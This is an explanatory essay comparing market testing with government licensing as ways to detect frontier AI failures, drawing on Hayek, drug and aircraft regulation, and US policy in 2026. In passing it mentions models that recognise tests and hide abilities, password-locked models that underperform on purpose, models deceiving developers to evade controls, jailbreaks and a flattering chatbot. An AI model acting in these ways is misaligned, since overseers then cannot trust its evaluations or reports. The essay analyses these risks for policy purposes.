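# Market Testing and Central Licensing as Ways of Finding Frontier AI Risks

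## The question and the two systems compared

Frontier AI models, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini, are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. They write text and software, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. They acquire these abilities by training on very large amounts of data, rather than having engineers program each one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that some abilities arise unexpectedly and are hard to predict even with full information about the training. A company can therefore release a model with a flaw that nobody on its staff has noticed.

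If a new AI model has a serious flaw, are people more likely to find it in time under market testing or under licensing? Under *market testing*, developers release their models, and customers, rival companies and outside researchers find the flaws by using them. Developers of flawed models lose sales, suffer damage to their reputations and face lawsuits. Under *licensing*, one public authority examines each model, and nobody may release it until the authority agrees.

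### Basic terms

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that anyone has reached at the time. That level keeps changing, which makes the term hard to define in law. California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training, counting those used in later fine-tuning. This threshold measures the size of the training effort and indicates little about how dangerous a model is. The law requires a state department to review the definition every year.

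A *failure* is a harmful behaviour, a dangerous ability or a defective safeguard that the developer did not intend or did not know of. The term covers more than malfunctions. A model that accurately explains how to grow a dangerous pathogen answers the question well, but its answer is still a failure if the developer did not know the model could give it or believed the safeguards would stop it. Safeguards are measures to prevent harm, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or filtering its answers. A *safeguard bypass*, commonly called a jailbreak, is a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block, sometimes just by phrasing the request oddly.

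An *evaluation* is a planned test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as a fixed set of virology questions or a simulated office in which the model has a chance to cheat. In *red-teaming*, people or programs deliberately try to make the model fail. Red-teaming can find more unexpected failures than a fixed set of questions can, but it can still miss some. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, compare it with the bank stress tests before 2008, which did not include a bad enough fall in house prices because nobody had imagined one.

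### Detection, decision and correction

Participants in the debate often conflate three steps. *Detection* means learning of a failure. *Decision* means determining from the available evidence whether the model may be released. *Correction* means repairing the fault, or stopping the harm, afterwards.

One organisation can detect a risk and another can decide what to do about it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had found formidable hacking abilities in its new model, Mythos. On 12 June the US Department of Commerce put export controls on Mythos and a related model, Fable, and the public lost access to both, as the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts. Even if the controls were right, that is not by itself a reason to think a government test would have found the abilities.

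An arrangement can also be good at one step and poor at another. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a drug off the market until its maker has tested it, but once the drug is on sale, the agency gets less information than it asks for. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the agency approved in 2008, which found that five years later the makers had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. In a market, by contrast, thousands of users may know of a fault within a day, but none of them can take the model down.

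### The two systems in pure form

In a pure market system, the developer tests the model as much as it sees fit and then releases it. Wider testing starts at release and does not stop. Most of the testers are customers who don't intend to test anything. They use the product as sold, with its safeguards on and its inner workings hidden, and give it tasks that no test designer would have written down. Researchers and competitors search harder for problems, usually with the same access. The people involved decide how to respond to a finding. A customer may complain, change supplier or sue, a researcher may publish, and the developer may repair the model if it is worried enough about losing business.

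Market testing works only if buyers can tell a safer model from a riskier one and have several to choose from. Frazier (2026) states both conditions in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, which argues for the market. On Frazier's account, buyers' knowledge is arguably improving, but the choice of models is far from wide enough, since OpenAI alone had about 60 per cent of the consumer market.

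In a pure licensing system, one authority tests each model before release, either directly or by ordering tests and checking the results. It can demand much deeper access than a customer has, including the model with its safeguards switched off and the developer's own test records. If it finds a problem, it refuses the licence or attaches conditions, and the developer has to obey. If a fault comes to light later, the authority can withdraw the licence.

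The authority must decide before it has any experience of the model in ordinary use, and tests have become a less dependable substitute for that experience. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Developers who test in-house have the same problem, but in a market more testing follows theirs.

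### Arrangements between the poles

American practice in 2026 sits between these two forms. In May, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Department of Commerce, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before and after release. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements, so every major American frontier developer was now taking part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets the testers measure capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide. CAISI therefore has the access of a licensing authority but not its power, since any improvements developers make in response to its findings are voluntary under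 the agreements.

An executive order of 2 June added a second channel. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), national security agencies build a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the government asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to any model that scores above the threshold, before even selected partners receive it. The order expressly does not create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The export controls on Anthropic's models followed ten days later. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. This was a *staged release*, in which a developer gives a model to a few users first and widens access as evidence comes in. OpenAI launched the model widely after the administration gave its approval in July.

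The Center for American Progress calls the result licensing in all but name, which seems a fair label for the decision step. It is much harder to judge how well the government detected risks, because outsiders could not see the standard it applied. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published the testing framework it had finalised in August.

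Disclosure laws leave release decisions with the developer and try to keep everyone else better informed. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, by the time they release a new model, a summary of their risk assessments. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law does not let any official block a release. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe this approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving public bodies the means to check what they say. They note that New York and Illinois have similar frameworks. The European Union's AI Act also requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents.

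How early such a law reveals a failure depends on what it defines as an incident. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers harm that has already happened: death or injury after someone steals or alters a model or after a loss of control, and damage from a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The developer must report this even if nobody is hurt, as long as it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe.

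Private audits are the newest of these arrangements. In September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that provides for internal controls, an internal oversight team, an external auditor or evaluator and a board committee. The companies have since promised to hire the auditors by 31 December, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also doesn't name a common auditor or a single method of testing. The auditors assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended. This checks the company's own search for failures, so an auditor could do the job well without discovering a new failure in a model.

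### Two ways to decide wrongly

A *false approval* is the release of a model that should have been held back. A *false rejection* is the holding back of a model that should have been released. A regulator can make both mistakes, and so can a developer that decides alone. Given the same evidence, a stricter standard leads to fewer false approvals but more false rejections. Better detection can reduce both, which is one reason to keep detection separate from the release decision.

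A false approval is easier to see than a false rejection. It may leave victims who can point to it, while people who would have gained from a model that never came out seldom know what they missed. Frazier, drawing on work by the legal scholar W. Kip Viscusi, argues that regulators who treat new risks as worse than familiar ones will delay products that are safer than those already in use. If the model on hold has better safeguards than the one on sale, a false rejection itself reduces safety. That harm is real, but the argument depends on the new model being safer, which the test was supposed to establish.

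### Four kinds of failure

How much harm an error does, and who is likely to notice it, depend mainly on how often the failure appears in ordinary use and whether anyone can undo the harm.

| | Harm can be undone | Harm cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|
| **Appears often** | A model invents a reference in a draft report | A model makes sexual images of real people on request |
| **Appears rarely** | A software agent deletes a folder that has a backup | A model gives working help with a biological weapon |

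Regular chatbot users soon come across an invented reference, and a reader who checks it can remove it. People also find the image tool's defect quickly, because they ask for such pictures, but finding it quickly doesn't help the person whose picture has already spread. The folder deletion might occur once in many thousands of runs, so a tester could easily miss it. When it happens, the owner restores the backup and the developer looks for the cause.

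Advocates of licensing worry most that a model will help someone develop a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. An *irreversible failure* is one whose harm nobody can repair or stop once it has begun, such as a large release of a pathogen.

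Neither property depends on the model alone. "Rarely" refers to the share of uses, so a rare failure can still happen often when there are many uses. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026. If each had just one conversation a week, a failure that occurs once in a million conversations would happen about 700 times a week, whether or not anyone recognised it. Deliberate attacks also affect how often failures occur, because a safeguard bypass that may never come up by accident can work nearly every time for someone who knows the wording.

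Whether a fault can be corrected depends partly on how the developer releases the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can change it or switch it off. Anyone can download the numerical parameters, or weights, of an *open-weight model*, and nobody can recall the copies. Harm can also come before release. Carpenter and Ezell observe that a failed drug poses little risk sitting on a shelf, whereas a thief who copies the weights of an unreleased model can use it. A licence that applies only at release comes too late to prevent that harm.

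### Who leans which way

Economists in the tradition of Friedrich Hayek and free-market institutes lean towards market testing. They cite what Hayek's readers call the *knowledge problem*, which is that the knowledge a planner needs is dispersed among many people, and some of it does not exist until they act. Others advocate approval regulation, in which the law requires testing and a regulator can veto the next step. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked Congress for an FDA-like regime in 2023, and *Certified Safe* (2024) urges governments to seriously consider one. Carpenter and Ezell are more doubtful, and expect a simple copy of the FDA to fit frontier AI badly. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* reports that two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have lobbied for licensing.

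Proponents of mixed designs want to divide the work between government and private bodies. *Regulatory Markets* (2026) argues for *licensed private evaluators*, private bodies that a government authorises to examine developers or their models. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* would let elected leaders decide how much risk to tolerate and leave evaluation to industry bodies under government oversight. Frazier, who favours market testing, concedes that having more companies at the frontier may make the worst outcomes more likely, including loss of control and the theft of model weights, but accepts that risk because a decentralised system at least has a way to correct itself.

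## How competition reveals failures nobody was looking for

The knowledge problem comes from Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992), an Austrian-born economist who spent much of his career arguing against central planning. It combines his argument about scattered knowledge, from a 1945 essay, with his argument about knowledge that does not exist yet, from a 1968 lecture. Opponents of AI licensing often treat these as one argument, but a licensing authority can do a good deal to collect scattered knowledge and much less about knowledge that nobody has.

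### Scattered knowledge

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, asks how a society can use its resources well when nobody has all the relevant information. He distinguishes scientific knowledge, which consists of general rules, from knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place." He grants that well-chosen experts may have the best scientific knowledge, though somebody still has to choose them. But nearly everyone has some knowledge of the second kind that nobody else has. A shipper, for example, knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows of opportunities that will be gone next week.

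A planner cannot get this local knowledge from statistics, which lump together things that differ in place, quality and other details, because the right decision may depend on those details. Hayek would therefore leave decisions to the person on the spot, who learns from prices what else they need to know about the wider economy. In his example, if a source of tin disappears or somebody finds a new use for the metal, the price rises and users economise without needing to know which of the two happened.

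Some local knowledge is also hard to put into words. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* links Hayek's point to the philosopher Michael Polanyi's idea of *tacit knowledge*, which people can use but cannot fully explain. The essay describes a bank manager who senses from a borrower's posture and way of speaking that something is wrong with a loan. She would struggle to list the cues, so no reporting form would capture them.

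An authority that tests AI models can hire virologists and cryptographers, whose knowledge is largely scientific. But it will know much less than a night nurse or a customs broker about how their work is really done and where a model's wrong answer would go unnoticed. The authority can partly remedy this by consulting the people who will use a model, putting some of them on its test panels, and requiring developers to report incidents, as California already does.

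### Knowledge that does not exist yet

Hayek's 1968 lecture, translated into English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002), treats competition as a way to find facts that would otherwise "remain unknown or at least would not be used". Reporting does not help find them. Hayek argues that it would be absurd to hold a race or an examination if everyone knew the winner in advance, and that competition between firms is likewise worthwhile only when nobody can predict the outcome. He thought people had to learn through competition which goods were scarce and how valuable they were, whereas textbook economics assumed they already knew.

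The Cosmos Institute essay gives the example of the Walkman. Sony's surveys consistently found no demand for a tape player that could not record, but co-founder Akio Morita launched one anyway in 1979. The surveys may have been sound, since people wanted a Walkman partly because it existed, and that demand could not have shown up in surveys done before the launch.

Lynne Kiesling and Yoon-Ho Alex Lee of Northwestern University apply the distinction between collecting knowledge and discovering it to regulators in *Epistemic Humility as a Principle of Adaptive Regulation* (2026). American agencies normally publish a draft rule and invite comments, which helps them collect scattered knowledge. But an agency that gathered everything anyone knew at the time would still not know how the market will adapt, which technologies will appear or how the regulated firms will respond. The need for discovery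 is therefore a stronger objection to a licensing body than the difficulty of collecting knowledge, because more reports, experts and computing power would help it collect only what somebody already knows.

How far the objection applies to AI depends on where a failure lies. Some failures are in the model itself. A model that can give working help with a biological weapon can do so from the day its training ends, even if nobody knows it yet, and a tester who asks the right questions can find this out. Other failures arise only when somebody combines a model with particular records, software and office habits, so testers cannot find them beforehand. Hayek's discovery argument fits these combinations exactly. For failures in the model itself, only a weaker version holds, which is that a large number of users will between them ask questions that a test team did not think of.

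A government laboratory can also make discoveries. Hayek compares competition with science, which also turns up facts that nobody could have predicted. But he says that science looks for lasting regularities, while competition uncovers particular circumstances that may soon change. If he is right, a public laboratory might do well at finding a technique that defeats the safeguards of every model, but badly at finding out what one model does with one hospital's records.

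Kiesling and Lee want agencies to act, but with provisional rules: pilot programmes, expiry dates and reviews after the fact. A licensing authority could work this way too, for example by granting six-month licences and using experience to decide whether to renew them. The discovery argument therefore counts heavily against a licence that an authority grants or refuses permanently after one round of tests, but less against licensing in general.

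### From one complaint to a change across an industry

A hypothetical example shows how the market process would work for an AI model. Three developers sell models that can handle routine office work. A company that manages blocks of flats uses the first developer's model to read tenants' messages, log repair requests and send jobs to contractors.

The three designs differ in ways that nobody thinks of as safety decisions. The first developer trained its model to keep records short, so the model merges requests that look like duplicates. The second developer's model keeps every request, and the third's asks staff when two look alike. Most of the first developer's customers run software help desks, where merging duplicates saves time, but the property company has a building with a flat 12 and a flat 12A, whose requests can look like duplicates.

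Both flats report a leak. The model merges the two requests, a plumber repairs flat 12, and the model closes the job. No test designer would have written a test for this situation, and the developer's own tests reward the model for tidy records. Water is still coming through a ceiling, so the tenant of 12A telephones. The manager searches the log and finds several more requests that were lost in the same way. She complains to the developer, gets a polite reply, and a month later moves the contract to the second developer.

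The loss prompts the first developer's engineers to read the complaint, trace the fault to the reward for short records, and retrain the model. Meanwhile, the second developer starts advertising that its model never closes a request without confirmation. Other property companies begin to ask for this, so the third developer has to offer it too. Hayek describes this as a kind of "impersonal coercion" in which firms that depend on the market have to copy an improvement whether they like it or not. He thought this was one of the main reasons people dislike competition.

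By the end, three developers have corrected or ruled out a fault that none of them was looking for, and no official had to know about it. But this depended on the tenant noticing the leak, the manager blaming the model and not the plumber, and a rival selling a model without the same fault. Such a rival is less likely to exist when a few developers dominate and train their models in similar ways. Acemoglu (2023) argues that even if Hayek was right to favour decentralisation, AI may have changed the case for it.

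The complaint was also more useful than the lost contract. Users of tin benefit from a price that leaves out the cause of a shortage, because they can respond correctly without knowing it. But a developer who loses a customer needs to know why, because engineers can't repair a fault until they know what it is. Markets for AI models therefore find failures mainly through what people say, and the loss of money gives developers a reason to listen. A bad complaints desk can lose the detail about flat 12A as easily as a government form can. Richard Danzig observes in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* that markets and bureaucracies both work by reducing reality to narrow inputs, such as prices or entries on a form.

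### Hayek's argument in the AI debate

Jeffrey Depp, a lawyer at the Committee for Justice, an advocacy group in Washington, applied Hayek's ideas to AI in several essays in 2026. *Only Markets Can Regulate AI*, from March, argues that many of AI's abilities and dangers are unknown until they emerge through use, so fixed rules risk suppressing the process by which people learn about them. Depp expects discipline to come from users, business customers, reputation and rivals. *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance*, which appears on the International Center for Law & Economics' site, argues that no level of government can regulate AI effectively, because regulators lack the knowledge to determine what AI should become, and even if they had it, politics would steadily turn limited oversight into extensive control.

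Depp's practical proposals are milder than this suggests. According to the Committee for Justice's summary, *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance* does not call for a regulatory vacuum. In *Certified Uncertain*, from September, Depp calls testing, red-teaming and independent investigation essential and objects only to making them a condition of release. On this view, no finite set of tests can show that a model will behave acceptably with every user, tool and software update. A laboratory cannot list all the ways hospitals, banks, farmers and criminals will use a model with their own data and for their own aims, and a weakness may come from a customer's workflow or another company's plug-in.

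This is a good account of why passing a test cannot prove a model safe. But an authority could still have grounds to refuse a licence, because a test can reveal danger. Depp's main example supports this. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI behaved in ways their developer had not foreseen, and the incident was discovered through a test rather than by a customer.

Writers differ in how much they rely on the market. Zhang (2025) writes that AI companies under sufficient market pressure will reduce the risks of their systems "automatically, voluntarily, and continuously". Moreira Tomei and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, also think market mechanisms offer strong incentives for safety, but they want standardised disclosures as well and do not claim that market forces alone can protect the public. The example of the flats shows why disclosure matters. The manager could change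 supplier sensibly only because she could find out how the rival model treated duplicate requests.

Dean Ball makes a narrower claim that does not depend on Hayek. Ball worked on AI policy in the Trump White House and was about to join OpenAI when he wrote *What Should Be Done* in June 2026, just after the government had cut off public access to Anthropic's Fable. He argues that nobody can work out good safeguards by thought alone, any more than anyone could have designed the whole practice of cybersecurity when software was new. Anthropic had released Fable with very tight safeguards. Ball disagreed with some of them but thought the caution was probably wise. With many people using the model, Anthropic could have quickly adjusted the safeguards to make it more useful without making it less safe, but the export controls prevented this.

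Ball's argument is convincing for safeguards that wrongly block harmless requests, but less so for safeguards that let dangerous ones through. Users often complain when a harmless request is blocked, so wide use soon gives the developer thousands of examples. Someone who gets a dangerous answer they wanted keeps quiet. The developer can still search its records for such cases, and wider use gives it more records to search, but somebody has to decide to look and has to recognise a dangerous answer. Ball's own example is about usability, where users provide plenty of evidence. He also wants outside auditors to examine the leading developers, so he does not expect experience of use to be enough.

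### Harm that costs the developer no sale

Hayek wrote about costs, wants and opportunities. Prices reflect these well because the person who wants the tin in his example also pays for it. Many AI failures harm someone other than the buyer, so prices reflect those harms less well.

Suppose the property company's model, in keeping its records short, also leaves out of its work orders a standing note that the ceilings contain asbestos. An electrician drills into one. The electrician did not buy the model, so has no contract to cancel, and any illness will probably appear decades later. Meanwhile, the property company likes its short work orders and renews the subscription. The developer's rivals see that the product sells well and may copy the feature. If the electrician falls ill in the 2050s, the developer will have replaced the model many times or will no longer exist.

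Harm to an outsider doesn't lose the developer a sale, however quickly it appears, and harm that appears late gives no early warning, even if the victim is a customer. If a model gives a customer bad pension advice, the customer may not lose money for five years, and by then the developer will have sold the same advice to its other customers. Faster communication between customers and developers helps with neither problem.

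The losses from discovery also fall on different people when the product is an AI model. Hayek admits that competition is an expensive way to find things out, and he reasonably asks critics to compare it with the available methods rather than an ideal. In ordinary business, though, a firm bears much of the loss when its experiment fails, as Sony would have if nobody had bought the Walkman. When a developer releases a model with an unknown fault, the tenant with the wet ceiling bears some of the harm that reveals it.

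Hayek also concedes that nobody can measure how well competition performs in the cases that matter. That would require a list of all the facts to be discovered, and anyone who had the list would not need competition. He relies instead on history, which he thinks shows that competitive societies discover more than others, but frontier AI has only a few years of history. Even a long list of failures found by users does not show what share of all failures they have found, and the same is true of a licensing authority's list.

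### Witt's objection

The economist Ulrich Witt makes a more basic criticism of Hayek. In *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013), Witt accepts that competition creates new knowledge. But firms compete by innovating, and nobody can predict the consequences of innovations. Witt argues that if the consequences are truly unpredictable, the benefit is ambiguous, because nobody is entitled to assume that they will be good. He therefore rejects the claim by defenders of free markets that the fast pace of discovery proves that markets serve the common good. In a 2011 version of the paper, he says more bluntly that Hayek ignores the fact that the discovery procedure induces competition by innovation as well as competition over prices and costs.

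The 1968 lecture partly supports Witt. Hayek discusses at length how an economy adjusts when most techniques are already familiar, and he expressly declines to address competition's role in technological progress. He does want people to be free to experiment with new procedures, but he gives little reason to think the results will be harmless to people who took no part.

The objection fits AI closely, although Witt was not writing about it. The competition that reveals failures in current models also produces new models with new abilities and faults, and may push developers to release them early. Users might find every serious fault in a model within a year, but they would still fall behind if a more capable replacement arrived after six months. Known and undiscovered failures would then both increase. This worry is partly compatible with the tradition that Hayek inspired. *An emergent order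 perspective on governance of generative AI* uses Austrian economics and is favourable to AI's decentralised growth, but it also draws on research into "perverse emergent orders".

### What liability, insurance and reputation can add

Hayekians argue that harm to outsiders can become a cost for the developer even when it doesn't reduce sales, because a market economy includes courts, insurers and a press. Depp relies heavily on these institutions. Existing law already covers fraud, negligent security, property damage and physical injury. Insurers can demand safeguards before they cover a firm, and business customers can put audit rights and a duty to report incidents in their contracts. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) likewise rejects the common view that fast technological change calls for fast new legislation.

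There is some evidence that lawsuits change what firms make, even when those firms aren't the ones being sued. Depp cites a 2026 study of medical devices by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, which found that during years of product-liability litigation, the firms being sued introduced fewer new products, and other firms in the same product categories introduced somewhat fewer. The litigation also led firms to develop safer devices.

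Depp adds that licensing may weaken this signal. In *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device barred state-law claims against the device's approved design and labelling. If Congress wrote an AI licensing law in the same way, people injured by a licensed model might lose their right to sue, and the developer would hear less about its failures after release. Congress could avoid this by stating that a licence is no defence, as Depp recommends for federal evaluations.

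But liability is weakest for failures that nobody was looking for. Depp wants liability to depend on control, fault, causation, foreseeability and provable harm, and opposes a special rule of strict liability, under which a developer could have to pay without having been negligent. This is a reasonable way to assign blame, but it also gives developers the defence that no careful firm could have foreseen a truly new failure. Strict liability would send a stronger signal, but Depp rejects it because developers would have to pay for misuse and careless installation that they do not control. Causation is a further obstacle, because the electrician would have to connect an illness to one ceiling, one work order and one missing line.

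Insurers have a similar difficulty, since they set prices largely from past claims and a new kind of failure has none. They can still ask sensible questions about a developer's precautions. Reputation works faster than either and can penalize firms for harm to outsiders, if somebody publicizes the harm and buyers care. In a summary of an April essay against AI "term sheets", non-binding political agreements on how firms should develop AI, Depp accepts that users may not understand the risks and that firms may not bear the full cost of the harm they do. According to the essay, these noisy signals still adapt faster than fixed rules. This is very likely true for faults that annoy customers. It is harder to believe for the case in the asbestos note, where there may be no signal for many years.

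### Failures that users will find and failures they will miss

Market testing should work best on failures that show up soon, in ordinary work, to somebody who pays for the model or can complain to the person who does. Examples include invented references, lost files, refusals of harmless requests and sudden drops in quality. Clashes between a model and local circumstances, such as the two flats, are also examples, and the market has a clear advantage over any central tester in finding them because the people who know the circumstances are already using the model. Business customers should be especially good at finding failures, since they can compare suppliers and often keep records.

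Competition should be bad at revealing failures when the harm falls on outsiders or comes late, or when the output looks like competent work. A model's small error in an engineering calculation may never draw a complaint if nobody repeats the calculation. Competition is even worse at revealing failures that customers enjoy. A chatbot that praises every business plan may keep its users longer than one that points out the flaws, and if so, rivals have a reason to copy the fault. Deliberate misuse poses a similar problem, because a person who wants help with a crime is pleased when the safeguards fail.

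Users may also find a dangerous ability in the model itself, but there is little reason to wait for them to do so. Most customers do not ask about pathogens, and few could tell an answer that works from one that only sounds plausible. Testers mostly need scientific knowledge to find such abilities, the kind of knowledge that Hayek was willing to leave to a body of well-chosen experts.

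## How a licensing authority tests a model

An authority that hires experts to look for dangerous abilities still has to decide what to ask them, what the developer must find out beforehand, and how much evidence is enough. Most proposals for licensing AI take their answers from how the United States approves new drugs and aircraft. Under this method, which Carpenter and Ezell call *approval regulation*, a regulator requires a firm to test a product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may take a further step, usually selling it.

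Many rules let a regulator require tests or block a release, but not both. An order that President Biden signed in 2023, for example, made developers report certain test results but gave no official the power to stop a release. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the two powers strengthen each other. A regulator can set detailed rules for experiments because it needs the results for its decision, and firms follow the rules because they cannot sell without approval.

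The regulator usually wants more proof than the firm does, so the firm tests more than it would have chosen to. Most of the cost of approval comes from these tests, and very little from the decision itself. Drug companies earn most from new drugs and will soon seek approval for another, so they have a reason to keep the regulator's trust even while their current products are selling well. AI developers replace their products even faster, so they would have much the same reason.

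### From the first plan to the licence

*Certified Safe* describes in detail how licensing could work for AI. It borrows mostly from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies new aircraft designs, and describes a hypothetical Federal AI Administration with power over any model that takes more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. California has since used the same threshold in its disclosure law. The hypothetical agency's licensing process has five phases.

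| Phase | What the developer provides | What the authority does |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | An estimate of the computing power that training will need | Decides whether the model needs a licence |
| Before training | The design, a timetable, forecasts of the model's abilities, safety measures and site security | Checks the application and authorises training |
| Training | Test results at set points, and a plan for safety experiments | Compares results with forecasts and writes the requirements for release |
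| Showing compliance | Results of the experiments, with arguments that the model meets each requirement | Repeats some experiments, then grants or refuses the licence |
| After release | Incident reports and repeated tests | Inspects, and can fine the developer or withdraw the licence |

The forecasts may be the most useful part of the scheme for detecting failures. Before training starts, the developer must predict the model's scores on set tests at several points during training, with a margin of error. A model that does much better than predicted has abilities its developer did not plan for, and the authority learns this months before any customer could. A board of officials and independent experts can then demand tighter security or pause the training. *Certified Safe* gives the example of a model that matches the best in the world when only a third of the way through training.

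Developers would have good reason to forecast carefully, since overestimating a model's abilities means paying for unnecessary security, and underestimating them risks a pause. But the forecasts cover only abilities that somebody has written a test for.

During training, the authority and the developer also agree on a *certification basis*, a list of all the requirements the finished model must meet. Aircraft requirements are very exact, such as the rule that emergency lights must stay bright enough for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA adds special conditions for designs with unusual features, and it set 32 for the Airbus A380. A model found to be able to use the internet by itself might also get a special condition, such as having to obey websites' instructions to automated visitors.

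The developer then runs the experiments. Testers must try to bring out the model's worst behaviour, using whatever techniques its future users will have. Some requirements are too broad for a single test, so the developer breaks the main claim into narrower ones until each rests on a result that somebody can check. The authority receives full access to the model, including its internal workings. It repeats a sample of the experiments, preferably without revealing in advance which ones, and can add its own private tests.

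The authority grants a licence only if it is overwhelmingly confident that the model meets every requirement, and the requirements have to be complete enough that a model that meets them all is safe to release. When there are many requirements, even small errors in the tests add up. If a safe model had a 99 per cent chance of passing each of 100 independent tests, it would fail at least one about 63 per cent of the time. The authority can sensibly ask for more evidence instead of refusing outright, but if it lets developers retake tests too freely, a dangerous model may eventually pass by luck.

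A developer whose model fails can change it and repeat a large share of the tests, or ask to release it in a more limited setting. If the authority approves a release, the developer receives a "deployment card" that states where and how it may offer the model, and any other use is illegal.

All of this depends on the authority testing the right model. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that cut emissions in the laboratory but not on the road, and similar cheating with an AI model could be harder to detect. Researchers have shown that a developer can "password-lock" a model so that it performs like a weaker one until someone enters the password. *Certified Safe* rates unlicensed deployment, including secret use inside the company, among the obstacles that need much more work. Hardware checks might eventually confirm which model a developer is running.

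### What an authority can find that customers cannot

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid form of a common drug for throat infections. Its laboratory had tested the flavour, appearance and smell. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison, which killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required firms to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

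The company had tested exactly the qualities that its customers could judge for themselves. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), from a research group critical of large technology companies, treats the production of evidence as the main lesson of drug regulation. It cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who wrote that people didn't know much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. On this account, the FDA's rules led firms to do research that would not otherwise have been done, as well as to hand over what they already knew. This partly answers Hayek's argument about discovery, since an authority can order a search without knowing what it will find.

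The lesson applies less strongly to the leading AI developers than to the drug makers of 1937, because several already test for dangerous abilities, and some have added safeguards in response to the results. A legal requirement would matter more for developers who skip such tests or cut them short. *Certified Safe* cites a press report that OpenAI pressed its safety team to rush testing to meet a launch date. The AI Now Institute also wants firms to show what a product is good for, as drug makers must, because its risks can't be weighed against unmeasured benefits.

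Governments can also use secret information to look for risks. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings and that evaluators from several agencies can take part. A tester who knows which pathogen a terrorist group has tried to make, or which weakness in a power grid is still unrepaired, can ask a model much more specific questions than a customer would. But outsiders can't judge whether the questions were any good, and a developer may learn that its model failed without learning enough to fix it. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) adds that government systems holding sensitive details of many models are a tempting target for attackers.

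The third advantage is that one authority sees every developer's models, including those not yet on sale. If its testers find a way around one model's safeguards, they can try it on all the others that week and learn whether the weakness is one company's mistake or a result of how the whole industry trains its models. Customers can compare only released products, and developers rarely see a rival's model before launch. Carpenter and Ezell caution that pooling evidence works only when the products are similar enough. Thousands of patients take the same drug, but two companies may adapt one AI model so differently that a finding about one version is weak evidence about the other.

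### The American arrangement in 2026

In 2026 the United States had several parts of such a system but no law joining them. CAISI mainly examines models for help with hacking and with biological and chemical weapons. It signed its first agreements in 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Tom's Hardware, it still had no permanent legal standing when it added the other major developers in May 2026.

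The separate 30-day review under Executive Order 14409 of 2 June deals only with hacking. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask for a ruling while they are still building a model, and the government helps choose the partners who receive a qualifying model next. Tom's Hardware reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days, but President Trump abandoned it in May.

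The law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the public may wait longer than 30 days, because a general release usually comes after the partners have had access.

This review covers a narrow range of failures. A model that is poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens would not qualify, and a government tester would see it only under CAISI's separate agreements. The Congressional Research Service notes that a major developer could also decline to take part, the definition could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to reveal the risks. The order provides no new money.

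The order makes the review voluntary, but the government can still use existing powers to stop a release. Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises compulsory licensing. But section 5 leaves intact every power that agencies already have under other laws, and the government used one of those, export control, against Anthropic's Fable model.

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6 supports the same conclusion. The administration approved the wide launch in July, before officials finished the testing framework around the beginning of August. Fenwick notes that the government is also an important customer of many of these companies, which makes its requests harder to refuse. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that even in late July it was unclear what counted as a frontier model and whether the framework would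 really be voluntary.

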